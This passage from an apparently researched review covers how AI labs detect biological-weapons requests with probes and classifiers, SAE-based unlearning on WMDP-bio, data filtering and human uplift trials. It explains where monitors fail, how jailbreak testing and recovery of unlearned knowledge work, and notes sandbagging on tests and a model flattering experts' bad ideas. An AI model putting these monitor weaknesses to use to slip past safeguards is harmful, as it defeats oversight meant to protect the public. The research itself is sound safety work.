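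Even finding irrelevant cues did not strictly require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed one in another dataset by examining SAE features. They then ran an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of general text and found the same cue where the probe scored highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had repeatedly been misled by promising SAE results at first, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

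A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar result for harmful requests in general. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Linear probes had a ROC AUC of about 0.999 on these new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

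The team had expected the opposite, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. But SAEs had contributed to the probes' success. The team had used SAE features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and had removed those differences before training. Otherwise the linear probes would presumably have learned them too.

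Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well SAEs break activations down into concepts. He thought a fairer test would have a person use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. One of the post's authors replied that people care about the concept of harmful intent, and that a clear gap suggests either that the SAEs are poor or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

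This dispute hardly matters to an evaluator who wants a detector, because a linear probe is simpler and usually at least as good. Marks's preferred test is close to what Bricken and colleagues did when they found the irrelevant feature and removed it. In monitoring, SAEs are probably most useful for inspecting the data behind a probe.

### Monitors cheap enough to run on every request

The main alternative to a probe is a separate language model that reads each request and classifies it. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The researchers trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of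 them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had used to get harmful answers from a model during an earlier exercise.

The best method tested copies the final layer of the model it monitors and retrains the copy as a classifier. The classifier reuses the output of all the earlier layers, so it adds about one layer of computation. Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential, so the compute estimates marked with an asterisk are only illustrative.

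| Monitor | Extra computation, relative to the guarded model | How well it detected harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier | about 25% | Very well |
| One retrained layer | about 4.25%* | Slightly better than the large separate classifier |
| Moving-average probe | about 0.1%* | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Mean probe | about 0.1%* | Worse than a separate classifier that costs 0.6% |

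The two probes cost the same but combine the scores of individual tokens differently. The mean probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt has little effect. The moving-average probe updates a running score at each token and keeps the highest value it reaches:

`running score = 0.5 × (this token's score) + 0.5 × (previous running score)`

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, including a dangerous passage of 20 tokens that each score 0.9, and the rest score 0.05. The overall mean is 0.067, barely above the background level. The running score climbs to 0.85 within the first four tokens of the dangerous passage and then approaches 0.9.

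These results come from fixed sets of prompts. Nobody had yet tried to defeat these particular monitors, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say such testing is necessary before anyone relies on them. Combining a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more creates a further risk, because a request that gets past the first monitor never reaches the second.

### Probes on Claude and Gemini traffic

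Anthropic later combined a probe with a separate classifier and tested the combination against attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

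The training examples have one label for each whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. This is a problem when two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, and they gave each token a weight in the loss that depends on its averaged score z̄:

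`weight of token t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)`

Averaging stops a single odd token from causing an alert. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −1, the average is −0.44, which counts as harmless, while 16 tokens that each score 2 average 2. The weights make a token whose averaged score is 3 count about 400 times as much in training as one at −3. Treating the shared opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's training loss, but a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless adds a lot.

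The best probe missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The two made different mistakes often enough that averaging their scores worked better than either alone.

Anthropic then ran the combined system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores requests without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a separate exercise, people spent about 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. They found one attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would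 give, but no attack worked on all eight.

Google has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. That research concerns requests for help with cyberattacks, so its error rates cannot be applied to biology, but some of the engineering problems are the same. On very long prompts, a probe that averaged across all tokens missed 99% of attacks. One design that used the highest token scores missed none but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The design the researchers selected averages scores within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

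Google's researchers also combined a probe with a language model. They sent the prompts on which the probe was least certain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either achieved alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates was large. When they set the probe's threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

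### Why most alerts can be false

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of which seek help with biological weapons. A monitor catches 95% of those 100 and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor rarely misclassifies a request, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. It flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, so an alert is strong evidence that a request is harmful. It multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.001, or 950. Because those odds start at about 1 in 100,000, an alert raises them only to about 1 in 105.

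ROC AUC does not show this problem, because it does not depend on how common harmful requests are and it counts performance at false-alarm rates far too high for practical use. A classifier with a ROC AUC of 0.96 could catch most harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or very few. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore scored their monitors only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a scale that gives more weight to the lower rates. Even a rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 false alerts in the example.

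Adding a second classifier can make alerts much more reliable. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half are correct. This assumes that the second classifier is as accurate on requests the first misclassified as on any others. In practice, the requests that both misclassify are likely to be the hardest to judge, such as detailed questions from people who study dangerous viruses.

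The refusal rate alone doesn't show what share of refusals are correct, because that share also depends on how many requests are harmful. At the 0.05% rate from Anthropic's test, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 refusals. If 100 of the requests were harmful and the system caught 95, about 2% of the refusals would be correct. If 2,000 were harmful and it caught 1,900, 38% would be correct.

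A company also cannot easily use the number of alerts to track how many people are seeking such help. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because more biology students started using the model, there would be about 1,000 extra alerts, ten times the total number of harmful requests.

False alarms are also more common for some harmless requests than for others. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security that resembled attacks. If biology is similar, the people most affected would be those with good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Mistakenly refusing one answer may be acceptable, but reporting a user to the authorities needs much stronger evidence. Repeated alerts from the same account would not be enough by themselves, because a vaccine researcher's ordinary work could trigger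 the monitor every day.

### What an alert shows

An alert shows that a request or exchange resembles examples that the monitor's developers labelled harmful, so its meaning depends on how they chose those labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's fast first-stage classifier detects whether content is related to biology at all, while the first stage of their own system targets attempts to obtain harmful material. A question about cell division might therefore be enough to trigger an alert from OpenAI's first stage.

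A probe's score also cannot establish intent. If a vaccine researcher and a terrorist type the same words into the same model, the activations and the score are identical. Information about the person, such as where they work or what else they have asked, has to come from outside the exchange.

An alert is little evidence of whether the model's answer is accurate. Google's probes and the 2025 Anthropic monitors read only the prompt, so they can raise an alert before the model has written anything. The newer Anthropic system also considers the answer. In their tests, however, the researchers judged harmfulness by how much relevant detail an answer contained compared with an unguarded model's, and a detailed answer can still be wrong.

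An alert cannot show uplift, because a monitor covers only people who have the model and does not record whether they succeed. The same probe could raise as many alerts on a model that gives real help as on one that repeats what any search engine would find. A release decision that relies on the monitor as a safeguard depends much more on how often determined attackers get past it, which cannot be inferred from the number of alerts.

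## Changing features to test their role or remove hazardous knowledge

A monitor needs only a correlation between a feature and a topic. Removing knowledge requires features that affect the answer, and other features active on the same texts may be the ones that supply the facts. To tell them apart, researchers steer the model: they change a feature, leave the text alone, and see what happens to the output:

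`x_new = x + (a − f_i(x)) d_i`

Here f_i(x) is the feature's current strength, d_i is its direction, and a is the strength the researcher wants it to have. The model continues its computation from x_new instead of x. Researchers in causal inference write this intervention as do(f_i = a) to distinguish setting a variable from observing its value. If the answer changes, moving the activation along d_i affects the answer.

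Setting the feature's strength, a, to zero removes its contribution, which tests whether the model needs it. Setting a below zero gives the feature a strength that the SAE never produces for any text, because ReLU keeps every strength at zero or above. If only negative values change the answer, the feature's direction can disrupt the model's computation, but the model may not normally rely on it.

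Changing one feature can also change others. In the earlier example with three directions in two dimensions, disease and weapons together gave the activation (0.5, 0.87), to which the SAE assigned strengths of 0.5 for disease and 0.5 for weapons. Setting disease to zero moves the activation to (0, 0.87), which raises the strength for weapons by 50%, to 0.75.

### Side effects of steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

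Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measures such side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered the model with 29 features related to social bias and political views, and gave the steered model two tests of bias and two of general ability. Steering within a moderate range, the same for all 29 features, did little harm to general ability. Steering beyond that range sharply reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions, in some cases until the model was unusable.

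Even moderate steering had effects that the features' labels did not predict. Turning up a feature for discussion of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the feature did not seem to respond to text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration by about 22%, compared with about 4% for a feature about immigration itself. The researchers had chosen the features by the text that activates them, and they concluded that a feature's effect on the output is not guaranteed to match that text.

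None of the 29 features concerned biology, but the result suggests that turning down a feature labelled "biological weapons" might not remove dangerous answers, or might remove other things too.

### The first tests on hazardous biology

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) was an early attempt to use SAE features for unlearning, or changing a model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. It used two small open Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, and measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-bio.

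Gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 44.0%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. If the model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.44, which makes k about 0.25. In that case, about 240 of the 560 correct answers were lucky guesses. Unlearning can't remove knowledge that a model never had, so lucky guesses make it hard to tell whether unlearning has worked.

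Farrell and colleagues therefore gave the model each question in all 24 possible orders of its options and kept only the 172 questions (13.5%) it got right every time. A model that always chose "A" would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders, so the filter removes questions the model gets right through luck or a preference for one letter.

Changing the order of the answer options does not remove clues in the options. The researchers found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, so a model with no knowledge of biology could nearly match gemma-2b-it's overall score by always choosing the longest one. When the researchers showed gemma-2b-it only the options, it still answered 39 of the 172 questions correctly in every order. For those 39, a lower score could mean that the model had lost the ability to guess from the options, rather than knowledge of biology.

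The researchers first changed a single feature, one that responded to text about evolution, natural selection and mutation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. Setting it to a sufficiently negative value made the model just as confident in a wrong answer. This change made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the answer choices. Features chosen at random from those active on the question either had no such effect or did more damage elsewhere.

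This is causal evidence that the direction can affect the answer, though the result at zero suggests that the model did not depend on that one feature. The effect also doesn't look like forgetting, because the model gave a false answer with certainty, whereas a person who forgets a fact becomes unsure. Farrell and colleagues say it is unclear whether random guessing or a consistent wrong answer is preferable.

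They then changed groups of features in gemma-2-2b-it that were often active on hazardous biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text. Intervening on 10 to 20 features greatly lowered the model's score on the filtered questions. For comparison, they used Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the weights so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations while the model processes ordinary text much as before. The two methods could lower the WMDP-bio score by similar amounts. The SAE method did more damage than RMU to answers on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would need to improve a great deal.

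In one control, whenever a selected feature was active, the researchers pushed the activation along the direction of another, randomly chosen feature. In gemma-2-2b-it, this worked much less well than the original method, so the selected directions themselves mattered. In gemma-2b-it, it worked about as well as the original method. The selected features in that model seem to have served mainly to determine when to disrupt its activations, and almost any disruption would have worked.

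### Intervening only on relevant prompts

Much of the damage came from changing features in text that had nothing to do with hazardous biology. In 2025, several groups tried to avoid this by changing features only under certain conditions. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reported that one such method preserved safe knowledge better than both RMU and the original SAE method. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adopted the WMDP-bio experiment but counts a result only if the model keeps more than 99% of its accuracy on unrelated questions.

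In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of tokens in each prompt on which at least one selected feature was active. If the share was unusually high, they changed the features throughout the prompt. Otherwise, they left the model unchanged. They tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 questions it had answered correctly with the answer choices in every order. Their method reduced accuracy on these questions from 100% to 29.6%, close to chance. Under the same 99% limit on side effects, RMU reduced it to 50.0% and the method of Farrell and colleagues to 59.2%.

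That is a large improvement, but the questions used to test for side effects covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, not general biology. In a further experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features simply by searching Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology", and this version also beat RMU and the earlier SAE method. A method could therefore score well on this test while blocking most of biology, which would make the model useless to a medical student.

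*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) completely separates detection from intervention. A classifier monitors the SAE features as the model writes, and if it detects the unwanted topic, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". The paper shows that, if the replacement reveals nothing, the expected leakage is at most the classifier's miss rate times the worst possible leakage. In tests on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the system lowered the score while general-knowledge performance stayed within 1% of the original. Although the paper calls this unlearning, the model's weights do not change and it keeps all its knowledge, so the method is closer to the monitors in the previous section than to knowledge removal.

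### Using features to change the weights

If an intervention runs alongside the model, someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) instead used SAE features to guide a lasting change to the weights. They selected features that were much more active on virology abstracts than on general biology text, then trained the model to keep those features' activations low on the virology abstracts while keeping its activations on the general biology text close to the original.

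They also tested high-school and college biology, which makes their results on side effects more informative. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B and includes ELM, another method that retrains the model. Fluency is rated from 0 to 2 on text about biological subjects.

| Model | WMDP-bio (%) | Ordinary biology (%) | General knowledge (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
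| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |

CRISP lowered the ordinary biology score by under 3 points, compared with 9 for RMU, so the features do seem to help separate hazardous from ordinary biology. Fluency still fell considerably. On Gemma-2-2B, RMU lowered WMDP-bio slightly further than CRISP, to 27.8% against 29.7%, but did more damage to ordinary biology. RMU's result was much weaker in the study by Muhamed and colleagues, which used the instruction-tuned version of the same model, partly because they set a strict limit on side effects. A ranking of unlearning methods means little unless we know how much damage the researchers allowed and which subjects they checked.

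The features that CRISP selected were mostly about viruses, the spread of disease and biological threats, but one was labelled as being about flowers and another as being about financial crises. The first also responded to text about viral replication, and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism. Either the SAE had mixed several concepts in one direction or the automated labels were incomplete. If the directions are mixed, suppressing them could also affect what the model writes about flowers and financial crises.

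A stricter control casts doubt on how much the choice of features contributes. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked text over repeated passes, to suppress directions selected with an SAE. They compared the result with suppressing the same number of random directions. At a strong setting, the selected directions lowered the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.0% to 26.8%, and fully random ones lowered it to 32.4%, about two-thirds as large a drop. The selected directions also did more damage to general knowledge. At a milder setting, repeated over three training runs, random directions lowered the score just as much as the selected ones.

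The model's written answers were more informative than its scores. It returned nothing for 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts when the selected directions were strongly suppressed, and for 90 when random directions were suppressed instead. Such a model can still score near chance on a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of four letters, which looks like successful unlearning.

### What a lower WMDP-bio score shows

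A lower score means that the model picks fewer correct options in that test. The model may have lost the knowledge, but the score could also fall because a gate blocks the answer, because the model has stopped producing text on the subject, or because it has lost a habit such as choosing the longest option. Whether someone could recover the knowledge depends on which explanation is right. Farrell and colleagues state that their method changes only the output and leaves the original knowledge in the weights. Muhamed and colleagues say that theirs does not guarantee complete removal, and Ashuach and colleagues warn that traces of knowledge may persist even after a change to the weights.

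Several tests can help explain why a model scores lower on hazardous biology questions after its features are changed. Researchers can read its written answers to check whether it is still coherent, and ask it ordinary biology questions to check whether it has lost the whole subject. To find out whether the hazardous knowledge remains in the weights, they can train the model further and see how quickly its score recovers. Fast recovery after training on hazardous text is ambiguous, because the model might be learning the material again. Recovery after training on unrelated text is much stronger evidence that the knowledge remained, because that text does not contain the answers.

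In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which retrains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. It lowered scores on WMDP-bio about as well as any method they tried, but routine further training on unrelated text soon reversed this drop. The model must therefore have kept most of the knowledge despite its low scores.

Companies and users often adapt a model after release. If the safety argument for releasing a model relies on a low WMDP-bio score after unlearning, an evaluator should check whether the score stays low after ordinary adaptation.

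### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues focused instead on preventing a model from learning the material, by filtering it out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and amount of training but different data, so any difference in what they know probably comes from the filtering. This is a cleaner causal experiment than changing a feature in a finished model, but it costs far more.

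A first filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the main training set. Many of these must have been harmless, but the researchers preferred to remove too much. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and cleared about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

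They trained the models only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on the standard WMDP-bio test. They found that always choosing the longest option would score 46%, slightly more than Farrell and colleagues counted, so the standard test could hardly measure what filtering had removed. They therefore made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models performed at chance on this second version. The researchers saw no loss of general ability.

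The filtered models also kept their low scores after further training on unrelated text. They withstood more than ten times as much further training on hazardous biology papers as models with earlier safeguards. The researchers do not regard this as a large amount in absolute terms. They think assembling good training material may be the harder obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

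Filtered models lack memorised hazardous knowledge, but when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, they used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, though no combination withstood every attack. The researchers argue that a model that depends on a search tool gives limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. This seems only partly right, because a novice who finds a technical paper may still need help understanding it, and a filtered model with good general skills might provide that help.

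In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, they compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and only 0.071 for the filtered one. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. Filtering therefore reduced viral ability more as models grew, with almost no effect on other proteins.

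Most of the average loss came from a single family of viruses, and performance on some other families hardly changed. Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost, so filtering offers little protection against someone who can easily obtain the missing data.

A filtered model that scores low on the stricter questions gives an evaluator better evidence of missing knowledge than a model whose features someone has suppressed, but researchers cannot yet explain this result by what happens inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that researchers could study how missing knowledge differs from suppressed knowledge inside a network, and they note that little such work exists.

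### Could the features themselves help with misuse?

Hazardous features may be withheld for fear that someone will turn them up instead of down. This concern applies mainly to models with public weights, because steering requires access to the activations. Even for these models, published features probably add little to what the weights already allow. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says that removing their safeguards is already easy and cheap, and that getting information from a model is only one small step on the long path to an attack. Turning up a feature also cannot give a model facts it never learned.

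## Testing uplift by behaviour

Whether a model's knowledge would help anyone depends on the person using it, so evaluators have built behavioural tests that resemble, to varying degrees, a novice working in a laboratory. In the simplest tests, evaluators question the model without involving a user. In the most demanding, volunteers work in a laboratory for weeks, and evaluators count how many succeed. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review results from several kinds of test and warn against directly comparing the tests' estimates of uplift.

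### Questions about facts and failed experiments

Knowledge tests such as WMDP-bio check whether a model can pick out a correct statement. They are cheap to run, but a model can score well without knowing the answers, for instance by choosing the longest option. Public tests may also be in a model's training data, so a high score could partly reflect memory of the answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a few participants found questions from two well-known tests posted in full online.

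Troubleshooting questions are harder to answer from a textbook. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Test-takers must work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), it has 322 questions, and about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in SecureBio's original study scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

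Strict marking helps explain why the experts' score looks surprisingly low for questions in their own field. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten.

Suppose every question had six statements, and someone judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. That person would get 0.78⁶, or about 22%, of whole questions right, which matches the experts' score. Judging 91% of the statements correctly would give 57%, which is in the range of the recent models' scores. A difference of 13 percentage points in accuracy on each statement could therefore more than double the score. The strict marking is still defensible, since one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

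Published VCT scores may also come from different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions but gives results for only the 107 that need no images. An evaluator comparing two models should check that both answered the same questions.

The VCT measures whether a model can diagnose a problem that an expert has already described in technical language. A novice would have to notice the problem, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and judge whether the answer was right. Someone also has to decide which experiment to run next, and models are worse at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this skill with 20 tasks from real drug-discovery and genomics records. (This is separate from LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions.) Each model saw the records up to a decision and chose the next step, and the researchers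 graded that choice against what the laboratory did.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test does not involve weapons, each model tried each task only once, and a choice that differs from the laboratory's is not necessarily bad. Even so, the results are a good reason not to equate a high troubleshooting score with the ability to run a project.

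Question-based tests were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that cannot answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to help much with virology, so a low score was decent evidence against uplift, provided the model was not deliberately underperforming. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, points out that companies could rely on this reasoning until models began to outperform experts on most biology tests. A high score is much weaker evidence of uplift.

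### Experts looking for dangerous answers

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length to try to get harmful help from it. Unlike a fixed set of questions, this lets them follow up on vague answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described such sessions. Several said that widely available chatbots had given them detailed information relevant to making and using biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

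Neither side's claim settles the question of uplift, because nobody compared the experts with similar people who had only a search engine. The experts also presumably reported their most worrying conversations, and readers can't tell how often a model gives such answers without knowing how many other conversations there were. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", which may be the most informative detail. Novices often don't know what to ask, so a model that also answers questions they didn't think of could help them more than one that only answers well.

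Experts also notice mistakes that a novice would miss. Anthropic asked biology experts to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent with help from its model Mythos, and human evaluators found flaws in even the best plans. One evaluator said some of the model's suggestions would have guaranteed failure. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the model often encouraged experts' unworkable ideas and elaborated on them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people involved in Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

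### Trials of written plans

Unlike red-teaming, a written-plan trial compares people who use a model with people who have only the internet. Both groups write plans, and experts grade them. Chan and colleagues describe two early examples. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans written with and without a language model. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

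*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic's later trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models found notable uplift on plans for acquiring biological weapons. The results contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The paper also notes that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. In groups that small, one unusually able person can change the result.

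Anthropic has also run trials in which participants write a protocol, or detailed plan, for a difficult virology experiment. The mean score was 0.52 in the trial of Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.61 in the trial of Claude Opus 4.5. The two trials gave participants different amounts of time, so the lower score does not show that the newer model was less helpful.

The number of critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make the real experiment fail, is easier to interpret. The Opus 4.6 protocols averaged 6.6, well above Anthropic's rule-out threshold of 1.8. Exceeding that threshold is evidence that the model has not reached the level of help that worries the company. Results for Mythos were similar. Experts with doctorates who used Anthropic's models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those who used only the internet, but every protocol still contained critical errors.

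Counting errors in a written plan could understate what a persistent person would achieve, because the trial ends when the participant hands in the plan. Outside the trial, someone whose experiment fails can go back to the model, describe what happened and try again. But graders cannot see the practical mistakes people make in the lab, so even a flawless protocol does not show that its author could carry it out.

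### Novices answering expert questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices tests designed for models and experts. Ten of the 57 participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds. They worked on long coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

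Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the VCT, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test asks similar laboratory questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Novices with models scored 41.3% on it, and the internet-only group scored 10.4%.

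The paper's main figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The control group's accuracy was about 5%, which gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, close to the paper's figure of just over 17%. Accuracy with models was therefore about three and a half times the control group's, which is still a large gain. The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies differ more when the starting accuracy is higher. For example, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise an accuracy of 50% only to 81%.

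Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results, including the VCT, where the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot knows as much virology as a virologist.

The models made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem. Participants with models scored 53.4%, and those without scored 58.2%. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from models helping participants find the right information quickly. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

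Another limit of the study is that its many answers to the written questions came from only ten people, most of them paid staff. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting language models, which a typical novice would lack. The abstract says that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past safeguards, but the main text says only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which includes people who never mentioned it.

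Participants were also badly overconfident. When they were completely sure of an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time. A confident mistake that loses one mark in a written test might waste weeks of work in a laboratory before anyone noticed it.

### Laboratory trials

Two public studies have randomly assigned novices to work in a laboratory with or without a model. In the smaller, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

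Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives inconsistent totals for the other group, which had either two or three successes. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the model contributed.

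The researchers thought the study was more useful for observing how people use models than for estimating the effect's size. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could handle images and sound often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that any uplift is visible. This works only if a fair number of people can complete the task with the model.

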